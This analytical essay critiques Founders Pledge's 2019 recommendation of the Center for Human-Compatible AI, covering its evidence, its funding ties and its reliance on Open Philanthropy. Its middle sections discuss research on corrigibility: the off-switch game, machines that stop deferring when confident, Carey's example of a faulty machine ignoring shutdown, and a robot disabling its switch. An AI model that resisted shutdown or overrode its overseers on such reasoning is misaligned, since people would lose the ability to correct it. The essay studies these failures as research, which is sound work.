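# Founders Pledge's recommendation of the Center for Human-Compatible AI

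## Founders Pledge, CHAI and the 2019 report

In 2019 Founders Pledge, a non-profit that advises entrepreneurs on giving, recommended the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) to donors who want to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe. CHAI is a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It studies how people can keep control of advanced artificial intelligence. The original list had three charities, and CHAI was the only one devoted to AI.

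### How Founders Pledge works

David Goldberg started Founders Pledge in June 2015. In its *10 Year Impact Report* (2025), he recalls that the idea began as a note to himself: what if company founders gave a share of their stock to the most effective non-profits? A founder's wealth usually consists of shares that are hard to sell, so the pledged money may arrive years later, or never. Members commit a portion of their personal proceeds "on liquidity", meaning when a sale or stock-market listing turns their shares into cash. Members who already have cash commit a portion of their current wealth.

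Pledges and donations are therefore very different quantities. According to Founders for Good's *Trustees' Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2021), pledges stood at $2.94 billion and the year's grants to working charities at $61.7 million. (Founders for Good was then the legal name of the British charity that trades as Founders Pledge.)

Founders Pledge's trustees divide a member's path into four steps: pledge, connect, learn and give. "Connect" covers contact with other members and with experts. "Learn" covers charity research and personal advice, in which an adviser asks what a member values, helps to pick causes and puts together a portfolio of charities. Members mostly "give" through a donor-advised fund, which is an account inside a charity. The donor pays money in, typically receives tax relief at that point, and later advises the charity where to send it. The charity then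 makes the grant. At Founders Pledge, a deployment team first checks the proposed recipient and confirms that the grant fits the organisation's charitable purposes, and then the trustees or their delegates approve it.

A recommendation is public advice from the research team that a charity is among the best places to give within a cause. It doesn't commit anyone to give. By the end of 2021 Founders Pledge had 26 recommendations, and it thought those charities could productively use up to $554 million. Members remained free to give elsewhere, and of the $61.7 million in grants that year, $24 million, or about 39 per cent, went to recommended charities. So a grant through Founders Pledge is weak evidence that its researchers had endorsed the recipient.

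Founders Pledge was directing less money when CHAI joined the list. The $24 million was a 135 per cent increase on 2020, which implies roughly $10 million for that year. The organisation's chief operating officer recalls on a Founders Pledge page that, in 2019, the money directed to "high-impact opportunities" about equalled the organisation's operating costs.

Founders Pledge has recommended CHAI and also lists it in *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community*, a database of organisations that have received money. The entry for CHAI has no date of first funding, so it does not show whether any gift came before the recommendation or because of it.

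Recommendations are also provisional. Founders Pledge's *Re-evaluating Prof. Philip Tetlock's forecasting work on existential risk* describes how a review works. The charity supplies an update on its finances and results, and a staff researcher then asks what has changed at the charity, in the world, and in Founders Pledge's understanding of the problem. A charity can lose its recommendation for reasons unrelated to the quality of its work, for instance because other funders are now contributing.

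### CHAI and its aim

CHAI opened in 2016, funded mainly by a $5,555,550 grant from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker (Conn, *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, 31 August 2016). Russell, who leads the centre with Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and other faculty, was already well known in the field as co-author of its standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. By September 2020 CHAI had nine faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty, around 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers and a staff of five, with branches at Michigan and Cornell.

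The centre's research starts from a criticism of how engineers normally build AI. Russell (2020) describes this approach as the standard model in *CHAI 2020 Progress Report*. The designer gives the machine a fixed objective to pursue and assumes that the objective is complete and correct. Russell's example of what goes wrong is the software that selects content on social media. Companies set it to maximise a quantity such as user engagement, and in his view this has led to an unintended drift towards extremes.

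CHAI's alternative is a machine whose only objective is to help people realise the future they prefer. The machine is explicitly uncertain what those preferences are and learns about them from human behaviour. This uncertainty matters most for control. A machine that is sure of its objective has a reason to resist being switched off, because it cannot achieve the objective once it is off. If the machine is unsure, it can infer that the person trying to switch it off probably knows of some harm it has missed. CHAI researchers formalised this as an assistance game, a mathematical model in which a machine must help a person whose goals it does not fully know. They first published it in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

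### The argument of the report

The recommendation appeared in *Safeguarding the future* (Halstead 2019), a long research report that John Halstead of Founders Pledge wrote for members. Halstead argues that humans have existed for 200,000 years, but civilisation could last for millions more if things go well. Whatever a donor cares about, be it happiness, knowledge or creativity, most of it may still lie ahead. He concludes that members who value future generations should make the survival of civilisation a top priority. He offers little to a donor who cares mainly about people alive now.

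Founders Pledge's *Existential risk summary* (2019), a short online version of the report, contains the remaining steps. (An existential risk is a threat of human extinction or of permanent damage to humanity's prospects.) Natural dangers such as asteroids and volcanoes have not wiped out humanity in 200,000 years, which is evidence that the risk from them in any one century is small. Man-made dangers have no such record. The Industrial Revolution raised both living standards and destructive power, and since 1945 nuclear weapons may have given humanity the means to destroy itself.

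Founders Pledge then gives several reasons why the problem receives too little attention. Future people would benefit most from protection, but they cannot vote or pay for it. A country that spends money on a global risk captures only part of the benefit. Political leaders rarely worry about events that have never happened. People react in much the same way to a million deaths as to a hundred million. This neglect is supposed to help donors, because a neglected field should still contain cheap opportunities, much as an uncrowded market does for an investor.

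That last step is weaker than the rest. The reasons explain why governments underspend, but a field can also be neglected because nobody knows what would help. Neglect makes good opportunities more likely, but it doesn't show which charities are good ones, so the case for any particular charity has to rest on its work.

Founders Pledge thinks the risk is "plausibly greater than 1 in 100" this century. It concedes that the risk is hard to estimate, and cites expert surveys and its own reading of the evidence. The summary gives no calculation for the figure and no threshold for what counts as a catastrophe, so the figure is best read as a rough lower bound that would already justify action. A footnote cites *The Precipice*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, for a higher estimate of around 1 in 12, but Ord's total in that book is 1 in 6.

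Founders Pledge ranks advances in biotechnology and AI as the greatest risks, with nuclear war and climate change "also posing some risk". It notes that scientists have already built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from scratch, and that the cost of making genes has fallen by many orders of magnitude. Biological weapons would be harder to control than nuclear ones because they are likely to be easier to acquire. A nuclear war could block out sunlight and disrupt farming for years, though experts disagree about how severe these effects would be. Climate change ranks lower because most of its catastrophic risk seems to be indirect, even though Founders Pledge puts the chance of more than 6°C of warming at over 1 in 20 under current policy.

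Founders Pledge argues that humans dominate the planet because they are somewhat more intelligent than other animals. Most AI researchers surveyed expect human-level AI within the next 100 years, and nobody yet knows how to make such a system reliably serve human interests. Existing systems tend to do what their designers specified, which is not always what the designers wanted. The mistake is usually trivial in a narrow task, but it might be serious in a highly capable general system with access to much of the world's infrastructure. Founders Pledge also worries that advanced AI could make one state unassailably powerful. CHAI's technical research would do little to prevent this, because it addresses unintended behaviour and not a government's use of a powerful system that obeys it.

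Founders Pledge sees three ways for donors to reduce the risk from AI:

- building a field of researchers who take safety seriously, which could help to create a culture of safety over the coming decades;
- technical research in computer science, which seemed to have made progress and could matter a great deal if advanced AI arrives sooner than expected;
- work on governance, then at an early stage, to study the coordination problems that AI creates and to raise awareness among governments.

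CHAI trains researchers, publishes technical work and advises governments, so it has some claim under all three headings.

### The other recommended charities

The earliest account of the list is in *Latest EA Updates for March 2019* (2019), a monthly round-up of news from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. The list names CHAI and two biosecurity organizations, the Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins University and the Biosecurity Initiative at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation. The Center for Health Security is a think tank that researches and campaigns for better policy on natural and engineered pathogens. The Stanford initiative brought together experts on biological threats.

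The list on the summary page is different and has five entries. Founders Pledge's *2020 research review* explains most of the change. Founders Pledge updated the report that year, kept CHAI and the Center for Health Security, and added three others. One was the biosecurity programme of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers. Another was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which analyses policy on new technology and national security. The third was research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock on forecasting global catastrophes, which Founders Pledge backed while warning that it would probably fail to produce usable tools. The new list omits the Stanford initiative, and the review gives no reason for its removal.

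EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, an entry on a discussion site for effective altruists, gives a different count, calling CHAI "one of the four organizations" that Founders Pledge recommended in the report. The edit history by Leo and Pablo (2022) shows that Pablo added the Founders Pledge recommendation on 4 May 2021, but not how he arrived at the number. Founders Pledge's *Safeguarding the Future of Humanity* offers one possible explanation. It describes an event at which participants chose between four recommended opportunities, which were the five on the summary page without the Center for Health Security. However, the organisers may have picked four from a longer list, or Founders Pledge may have dropped the fifth by then. For the end of 2020, five is the better figure, because Founders Pledge itself gives it in the summary and the review.

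### Dating the recommendation and the write-up

CHAI (2019) announced the recommendation on its website on 12 June 2019, and repeated the news in the EA Newsletter (2019) of 11 July. The recommendation was already public by the end of March, when the monthly round-up carried it. Leo and Pablo cite the report as a work of January 2019, updated in December 2020. The document may be dated January, and Founders Pledge may have begun to publicise it in March, but this is a guess. It is certain only that Founders Pledge recommended CHAI no later than March 2019.

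The pages now online call for more caution. Founders Pledge labels the summary "last updated in 2019", but that cannot be true of the whole page, because *The Precipice* came out in 2020 and three of the five charities joined the list that year. Founders Pledge says there that its overall views have not changed, so the main argument probably dates from 2019, though the exact wording, including the 1 in 100 estimate, may not.

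Founders Pledge makes the case for CHAI itself on a separate, undated page, *Center for Human-Compatible AI*. This page must be a later revision, since it mentions that CHAI held its 2020 workshop online because of the pandemic and was funding and training 25 to 30 doctoral students in the 2020–21 academic year. A closing message from CHAI's leadership also repeats whole passages of Russell's progress report, dated 30 September 2020. The revision probably dates from December 2020. This fits Leo and Pablo's date for the updated report, and Clare and Goth (2020) published the companion page, *Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins University*, on 21 December.

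The gap limits what anyone can conclude about the original decision. Founders Pledge now cites Russell's popular book *Human Compatible* as evidence of CHAI's influence, but the book came out in October 2019, at least six months after the recommendation. It also cites a workshop with 85 attendees, which took place in May 2019. Founders Pledge cannot have relied on either when it first chose CHAI. Other achievements, such as the 2016 paper on assistance games, came before the recommendation, but the current page does not distinguish the 2019 text from what staff added later.

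## The case made for CHAI's work

Founders Pledge relies partly on Open Philanthropy's judgement of CHAI, but it also makes a case of its own. Set out as an argument, the case has three premises:

1. CHAI does important technical research. In particular, it introduced the assistance game and proved that the approach leads to machines that benefit people and defer to them.
2. CHAI trains new researchers and connects existing ones, in a field that is still small.
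3. CHAI's leaders have the academic standing to influence governments and the public, and they use it.

Founders Pledge concludes that CHAI is "one of the best donation opportunities available" to people concerned about AI safety.

Founders Pledge draws its conclusion about what the next donation would do from what CHAI had already done. To accept that conclusion, a donor also has to believe that more money would buy more of the same kind of work. Founders Pledge comes closest to arguing for this when it remarks that CHAI could open branches at other leading universities.

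### The claim about a proof

Founders Pledge credits CHAI with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the original name for the assistance game, and with a proof that machines designed this way will benefit people and be "necessarily deferential to humans". If this second claim were true without qualification, CHAI would have solved the problem of control, at least on paper. The footnote's only source is the original CIRL paper, which contains no such proof.

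*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a number that only the human knows, such as how much she prefers one product to another. The robot starts with a range of guesses about this number and revises them as it watches her act.

One of their examples shows why it matters that both players know they are in a game. A human can make two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that she prefers staples, probably by a wide margin, and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02, but the robot can infer that she is nearly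 indifferent, so it makes 50 of each, worth 50.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove three theorems about such games. The first reduces the two-player problem to a planning problem for a single decision-maker, which is much easier to solve, though still hard. The second shows that once the teaching is over, the robot should act on its average estimate of the human's preferences. The third shows that an expert's efficient work is not always the best way to teach the robot. None of the theorems concerns switching a machine off. In their conclusion, the researchers warn that the reduction assumes designers can program both players to follow a shared plan, which is "clearly infeasible in reality". They describe machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along" as a hope for future work.

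The footnote dates the paper to 9 June 2016, almost three months before the centre's public announcement. The paper's acknowledgements list CHAI among its funders, but the idea already existed by 2019, so donors that year were not being asked to pay for it.

### The off-switch game

Founders Pledge probably had a different paper in mind. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot considering an action without knowing whether the human would like the result. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. The paper proves that if the human always allows good actions and blocks bad ones, letting her decide is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better when the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

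Some simple numbers show how this works. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Letting a faultless human decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad.

So the robot defers, and nobody had to program it to obey. It defers because the human knows something it doesn't.

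Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. She allows a good action with probability 0.6 × (1 − *e*) and a bad one with probability 0.4 × *e*, so deferring is worth 6 − 10*e*. When *e* exceeds 0.4, this falls below 2, and the robot expects to do better by ignoring her.

The threshold of 0.4 matches the probability that the action is bad because, with equal stakes, a robot that favours acting will defer only while the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is 90 per cent sure of its plan stops deferring when it thinks the human errs more than 10 per cent of the time, and one that is 99 per cent sure stops when it thinks the error rate is above 1 per cent. Confident robots are presumably the ones people would most want to stop, but they have the weakest reason to defer.

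Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this, giving the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should certainly not offer its passenger an off switch. They also show that designers cannot solve the problem by making the robot extremely unsure of everything, because such a robot is of little use, and the loss grows with the number of options it has. Finally, they point out that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in their model. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, gather information from them, and then decide for itself.

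An accurate claim would therefore be that the robot defers if it is uncertain, its uncertainty is of the right kind, and it thinks the human is a good enough judge. CHAI's own description is a little more careful than Founders Pledge's. In *CHAI Progress Report*, Russell (2022) writes that machines built on the centre's principles are provably beneficial "under some conditions", although he says without that qualification that they defer and let people switch them off.

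### What happens when the assumptions fail

The most direct challenge to how much these conditions matter in practice was available well before the recommendation. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) considers what happens if the programmers make a mistake. In his example, a machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the human wants. The two cases are equally likely. In one machine out of ten, however, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so the machine values the risky action at either 2 or 54. The faulty machine takes the risky action whatever the human tells it, and it ignores an off switch if one is added.

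The faulty machine disregards an order to shut down because it cannot represent the possibility that its own formula is wrong. It treats the order only as evidence about what the human wants, and it prefers the risky action in both cases. This happens even though Carey assumes that the machine expects the human to err less than 1 per cent of the time, which should make the order overwhelming evidence that something is wrong.

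Any design fails if somebody builds it badly, but an off switch is meant for that situation. Carey concludes that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button" and recommends a small, separate shutdown module that engineers can verify. Even that module needs careful design, since in some of his examples the machine finds a way to avoid the button. He still thinks it quite feasible to describe a system with the right properties within CHAI's framework.

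CHAI knew of this result. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, which CHAI counts among its own research, cites Carey for the point that a machine may still resist correction if its designers specify its uncertainty badly. It appeared in June 2020, probably about six months before the current write-up, so Founders Pledge could have found the qualification there.

Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that deference can fail even without a programming error. In one example, an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. The gain from asking is so small that it disappears if there is about a 1.2 per cent chance that Alice's answer misrepresents her preferences.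 People mishear each other, lie and deceive themselves, so errors could easily be that common.

Neth's other argument concerns learning. The off-switch result resembles a theorem that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off on average. That theorem assumes the agent maximises expected value and is certain to revise its beliefs by the standard rule of probability. An agent that gives special weight to the worst case may reasonably refuse information because it could be misleading. No realistic machine can apply the standard rule exactly in every case, since the computation is too hard.

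Neth accepts that a machine that starts from sensible beliefs may be doing its job when it overrides a confused human. But CHAI's approach was appealing because designers would no longer have to specify human preferences correctly in advance. If safety now depends on giving the machine the right starting beliefs about those preferences, designers face much the same problem again. This seems to be the most serious objection to the claim of a proof, because it applies to any guarantee of this kind. A theorem needs strong assumptions to prove much, and machines that satisfy them may never exist.

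None of this refutes the central idea. Although uncertainty about a human's preferences is not enough to make a robot leave its off switch alone, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) offers a proof that such uncertainty is necessary when the human has limited rationality.

### Whether assistance games work in practice

At the time of the recommendation, assistance games were mostly theoretical. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) had presented a much faster way to solve them, which also allowed for humans who are not perfectly rational. But researchers could still solve only tiny games, typically with around ten possible goals or fewer.

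In the first large test, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025, *AssistanceZero*) built an assistant that helps a player construct a house in Minecraft without being told what the house should look like. There are more than 10^400 possible houses. With a standard learning method, most blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. The researchers then split the task between a neural network, which predicts the player's goal and next move, and a search procedure, which uses those predictions to plan.

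With a simulated player, the new assistant built about a quarter of the house and cut the player's actions from 245 to 179. Human participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper and 4.0 for the human expert. It also learned from correction, often removing the other misplaced blocks after a participant removed one.

This is good evidence that assistance games can produce useful assistants. It is weaker evidence on safety, since the study measured how well the assistant helped with building, not whether it was willing to be switched off. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare their method with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual final stage in training chatbots, because that method was hard to apply to the game. They describe how an assistance game could be used to train a language model, but leave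 doing so to future work.

The theory has also advanced. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) presents the first efficient learning methods with a performance guarantee for games that a human and an assistant play repeatedly. Over many rounds, the pair's average reward approaches at least 63 per cent of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a higher share unless a widely held belief about the limits of computation is false. The guarantee holds only if the human also follows a prescribed algorithm, which few people will do, and it does not cover whether the assistant defers to the human.

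*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) identifies a limit on what a machine can learn about a person's goals from ordinary behaviour. If the same action is the best choice under two different goals, the machine cannot become certain which goal is the right one, however rational it believes the human to be. This is the same problem as in the staples example, and it is why CIRL gives the human a reason to teach.

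The research as a whole supports a more modest first premise. CHAI turned a vague worry about control into a precise model that its critics could test and its students could extend, and researchers were still getting results from it ten years later. That achievement is probably a good reason to fund a research group, but it is different from the one Founders Pledge describes.

Founders Pledge also notes that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted the CIRL paper and two others from CHAI, and concludes that these are some of the best-received safety papers among machine learning researchers. Acceptance shows that expert reviewers found the work sound and interesting, but Founders Pledge offers no evidence on whether other researchers went on to use it.

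### Training researchers

Founders Pledge supports its second premise mainly with numbers. CHAI had 25 to 30 doctoral students and usually took about seven interns a year, some of them students and others people in technical jobs who wanted to move into AI safety. The May 2019 workshop cost roughly $85,000, or about $1,000 for each of its 85 attendees, and the 2020 online workshop drew 150 people. Former members had gone on to Stanford, Princeton, MIT and the AI company DeepMind.

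Russell reports that six students finished their doctorates between mid-2020 and the end of 2021 and took jobs at DeepMind, MIT, Cornell Tech, Stanford, Oregon State University and the driverless-car company Cruise. Elsewhere, the same document describes the person who went to Oregon State as a postdoctoral researcher, so the number of new doctorates may be five. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the lead author on the CIRL and off-switch papers, became an assistant professor at MIT, where he could train his own students.

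Berkeley is among the best places in the world to study AI, and its doctoral students tend to get impressive jobs like these whatever they work on. Some of CHAI's students would surely have come to Berkeley without it, and some would have worked on safety anyway. A donor wants to know how many people are in the field because of CHAI, but the figures only count those who passed through it.

CHAI could have gathered better evidence by asking its interns what they would have done otherwise, or by comparing them a few years later with applicants who narrowly missed a place. Someone could also have checked how many graduates still worked on safety after five years. Evidence for the workshops' value could have come from joint papers or new projects that began there. In one small example, Neth thanks the audience at a later CHAI workshop for discussing his paper, which criticizes CHAI's best-known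 result. Founders Pledge says only that the meetings "may be valuable" for relationships and ideas. It defers to Daniel Dewey, an expert at Open Philanthropy, on CHAI's effect on the growth of the field.

One could reasonably reply on CHAI's behalf that a young field needs supervisors more than enthusiasts, and that in 2019 very few senior academics would supervise a thesis on the control of advanced AI. Without CHAI, a talented student at Berkeley might have become an excellent researcher in another part of computer science. This makes the second premise quite plausible, but the argument rests on conditions in the field, and the figures add little support.

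### Public influence and academic standing

The evidence for the third premise is mostly about Russell. Founders Pledge lists his book *Human Compatible*, his TED talk, his appearances at Davos and the Nobel Week Dialogues, and his status as an independent observer at the Global Partnership on AI, an international body that then had 15 members. It also mentions that he has advised numerous governments and co-wrote the film "Slaughterbots". Since AI risk is controversial, Founders Pledge believes that a respected academic who takes it seriously is especially valuable.

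Russell's prominence continued to grow. He lists 29 invited talks in the 18 months to the end of 2021, including the BBC's Reith Lectures, which he says reached tens of millions of people. He also says CHAI advised extensively on draft regulations in the European Union and the United States.

Founders Pledge doesn't say which of these things donations to CHAI paid for, or what any of them cost. *Human Compatible* is a trade book, and the BBC and the World Economic Forum invite Russell because of his reputation, which predates CHAI. The centre may well have helped by giving him staff, colleagues and research to talk about, but nobody has shown how much less he would have done without it.

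"Slaughterbots" is the weakest item on the list. CHAI researches machines that do something their designers did not want, but the film opposes autonomous weapons, which are dangerous because they do what their owners want. The figure of 70 million views comes from the Future of Life Institute, a separate non-profit, which described the film in its 2018 annual report as part of its own campaign for a ban. A donor who wanted more films like it would have had better reason to give to the institute than to CHAI.

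### What independent donors thought

Two private donors who published comparisons of AI safety organisations also considered CHAI, and both found a reason not to give. One wrote in December 2017, more than a year before the recommendation. This donor thought the research was good and the team promising, and described the off-switch work as thoughtful, but was not convinced that machines would accept correction as reliably as safety requires. The donor decided against giving because CHAI was apparently not looking for more money at the time, but could imagine funding it if that changed.

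The same donor gave almost no weight to outreach, partly because it is hard to measure and partly because progress seemed more likely to come from persuading AI researchers with good technical work. The donor also thought campaigns aimed at the general public might do harm. On this view, much of Founders Pledge's third premise either doesn't support the case for CHAI or weakens it.

The other donor, writing in November 2024, had nearly the opposite strategy. This donor doubted that technical research would make advanced AI safe in time and preferred to fund advocacy for regulation. The donor approved of Russell's advocacy, but Russell did not seem to be short of money, so another gift to CHAI was unlikely to produce more of it. The donor spent only an hour or two on each organisation and wrote a single paragraph on CHAI, so the verdict is a weak test of the centre's work as a whole.

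These two donors disagreed about almost everything that Founders Pledge counts in CHAI's favour, but both doubted that CHAI needed their money. No evidence about its past papers, students or lectures could settle whether it did.

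## How far the recommendation relied on Open Philanthropy

The first reason Founders Pledge gives for recommending CHAI is that Open Philanthropy recommends it as "one of the highest-impact organizations working on AI alignment in the world". Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people want. Founders Pledge defers to Open Philanthropy's Daniel Dewey on technical research.

### When deference is reasonable

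Deference means accepting another evaluator's judgement in place of one's own investigation. There is nothing wrong with this in principle. An adviser that covers many causes can't employ a specialist in each, and a hurried investigation of one's own may be worse than a careful one by somebody else. Whether it is reasonable in a particular case depends on four things:

- whether the other evaluator knows more about the subject;
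- whether its judgement is still current;
- whether it was answering the same question;
- whether it is independent, both of the charity and of the evaluator that defers to it.

Open Philanthropy knew more than Founders Pledge. Dewey spent most of his time thinking about how Open Philanthropy could use its resources to reduce AI risk, and its staff had talked with Russell several times before 2016 about funding his work.

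Open Philanthropy may also have known things that it could not easily publish. Sempere (2021), in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, raises this point about the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which joined Founders Pledge's list in 2020. A donor might defer to Open Philanthropy on that centre more than usual, because the funder may have private knowledge and because theories of policy change are hard to explain. The argument is weaker for CHAI because its main product is published research, which any specialist can read. Outsiders still know much less about how well CHAI is run or what it would do with more money.

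### What the cited pages contain

The write-up cites two Open Philanthropy pages. The older one explains the $5,555,550 grant that launched CHAI. Open Philanthropy hoped that a new centre would make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and move into it, and would make the subject part of mainstream machine learning. Its study of how philanthropists build academic fields, then in progress, suggested that successful efforts very often included new centres. It also wanted to support Russell, whom it considered an effective communicator with a good reputation. These were sensible reasons to start a centre, but CHAI had no results yet to judge.

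Open Philanthropy also forecast a 50 per cent chance that, two years later, CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of its own technical advisers would think CHAI had a reasonably good reputation. CHAI seems to have missed the spending target, since an independent reviewer who surveys AI safety charities each year put its 2018 spending at $1.45 million. Slow spending is a minor fault in a new research centre. The forecast is more useful as a sign of how unsure Open Philanthropy was of even this modest success.

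The other page is a set of suggestions for individual donors that Open Philanthropy staff published in December 2017. Dewey's entry on CHAI is one paragraph plus instructions for donating. He thought there had been "some evidence" that CHAI was helping the technical field grow, and gave two examples. The NIPS conference (now NeurIPS) had accepted the CHAI paper *Inverse Reward Design* for an oral presentation, which only a small share of accepted papers get. CHAI researchers had also reported that many applicants to Berkeley's doctoral programme in AI mentioned safety as a possible research focus.

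Founders Pledge kept some of this material and changed the rest:

| Subject | Open Philanthropy, 2016 and 2017 | Founders Pledge's write-up |
|---|---|---|
| CHAI's effect on the field | "Some evidence" of a positive effect, with two examples | "Some evidence", without the examples |
| Reception of its papers | One paper, with an oral presentation, is the best-received safety paper Dewey knows of | Three papers are among the best received, because NeurIPS accepted them |
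| Russell's focus on extreme risks | Appears greater than that of any comparable academic the funder knows of | Is greater than that of any comparable researcher |
| Research topics | Four topics that the centre "may focus on" | Nearly the same four, as the centre's actual focus |
| Strength of endorsement | A "reasonably strong" option | One of the highest-impact organisations in the world |

Dewey's claim about how well researchers had received CHAI's work rested on the oral presentation. Founders Pledge omits the presentation and extends the claim, with less evidence, to papers for which it reports only acceptance. The list of topics matters less, and both organisations may have got it from CHAI. Still, it is odd that a description of the centre in its fifth year matches a list, written before the centre opened, of what it might do.

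### Dewey was answering a different question

The endorsement changed the most. Open Philanthropy warned that its staff's suggestions "shouldn't be taken as outright recommendations", because a staff member might not think the option they suggested was the best available. It did not expect the brief explanations to persuade anyone who didn't already put a lot of weight on that staff member's judgement.

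Dewey added a disclaimer that he worked on how Open Philanthropy should use its money, which he called "a very different question" from how an individual should give. He encouraged donors to investigate for themselves and read arguments from many people. Founders Pledge advises individual donors, so this warning applied directly to its members.

CHAI was only one of five options Dewey listed for AI, and he gave his own money to another, a fund that his colleague Nick Beckstead managed. He reasoned that money goes further when someone with time and experience gives it out in larger amounts. CHAI is an academic centre, and when Dewey suggested a lottery that pools small donations, he remarked that small donors generally find it hard to make effective academic grants.

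The 2017 post may have influenced Founders Pledge more than its citation in a single footnote suggests. All three charities on the original 2019 list (CHAI, the Center for Health Security and the Stanford biosecurity initiative) appear in the post. Given that Founders Pledge cites the post, it seems at least as likely that it used the post as a shortlist as that the two evaluators independently chose the same charities on their merits.

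### Whether the judgement was current

Dewey made his suggestion when the centre was little more than a year old. That was about 15 months before the recommendation became public and about three years before Founders Pledge probably revised the write-up, which is a long time for such a new centre.

Open Philanthropy's later grants suggest that it still thought well of CHAI. In January 2019 it recommended $250,000 for machine learning engineers to work with CHAI. According to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI ML Engineers*, Open Philanthropy had come to believe, after conversations with professors and students, that CHAI could make more progress with more engineering support. (Good Ventures is the foundation that has supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money.) In November 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $200,000 over two years for graduate student and postdoctoral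 research, and $705,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports university groups, for its work with CHAI. Dewey investigated both November grants.

Founders Pledge could have cited these grants when it revised the page. They would have been better evidence than the 2017 post, because by then Dewey had seen three years of CHAI's work.

### The unpublished research

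Founders Pledge may have known more than its footnotes show. The write-up thanks "current and former staff" at Open Philanthropy for their expertise and for background research, so somebody there may well have said in private that CHAI was among the best organisations in the field. This is more believable because Open Philanthropy awarded CHAI a renewal about twice the size of the launch grant in January 2021, and was presumably already pleased with the centre a month earlier.

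This reply is fair, and it is probably enough to defend the claim that Open Philanthropy thought highly of CHAI. It helps the reader much less, because Founders Pledge doesn't say what the staff found, when they found it, or whether they were considering the next donation from an individual or the next grant from a very large funder. A member who wanted to check the reasoning would have to trust Open Philanthropy as well as Founders Pledge.

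### Open Philanthropy's grants to Founders Pledge

Founders Pledge discloses that Open Philanthropy "has made several unrelated grants" to it. The write-up gives no amounts, but the grants are public. The first, in 2016, was $1,032,947 over two years, intended for a developer and for expansion into Germany, France and Sweden. Three more followed in February 2018. They came to $5,222,653 over three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Founders Pledge — General Support (2018)*, a figure it updated in September 2019. These three grants were meant to let staff spend less time on fundraising and more on pledges and advice, and they covered the period in which Founders Pledge recommended CHAI.

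Founders Pledge received a further $1.5 million in December 2020 (Open Philanthropy's *Founders Pledge — General Support (2020)*), probably the same month as the revised write-up. That brought the total to about $7.8 million. It received another $1 million in 2021, $2.25 million in February 2023 (Open Philanthropy's *Founders Pledge — General Support (2023)*) and $4 million in March 2025 (Good Ventures' *Founders Pledge — General Support (2025)*).

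None of this shows that Open Philanthropy paid for the recommendation. The grants were for general support, Founders Pledge disclosed that they existed, and no published condition links them to CHAI. Open Philanthropy's only obvious financial interest in the result was that other donors might share the cost of a centre it was already funding.

The grants affect how much weight the agreement between the two organisations deserves. Founders Pledge had some reason to avoid publicly disagreeing with a major funder, and Open Philanthropy was judging a centre it had launched. Open Philanthropy also funded Founders Pledge partly to support effective altruism, so one would expect the two to think alike. Beckstead investigated both the 2018 grants to Founders Pledge and the 2021 renewal for CHAI.

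A donor should therefore treat the endorsements from Founders Pledge and Open Philanthropy as only slightly stronger evidence than a single endorsement. The same caution applies to *Research notes for "Beneficial artificial intelligence"* (Townsend, 2021), because Townsend based a page for the charity Giving What We Can primarily on the work of these two organisations.

### The missing figures

The write-up does not estimate cost-effectiveness, such as the cost of each additional safety researcher. This is a real gap but an understandable one, since Sempere tested quantified evaluations of similar organisations and did not arrive at estimates that could rank them. One charity in the review, which studies how to feed people after a catastrophe, had a model that gave about 95 per cent confidence that an extra dollar did more good there than in AI safety. With Sempere's own inputs, the figure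 fell to roughly 50 per cent. An estimate for CHAI would have opened Founders Pledge's assumptions to criticism, but it would not have deserved much trust.

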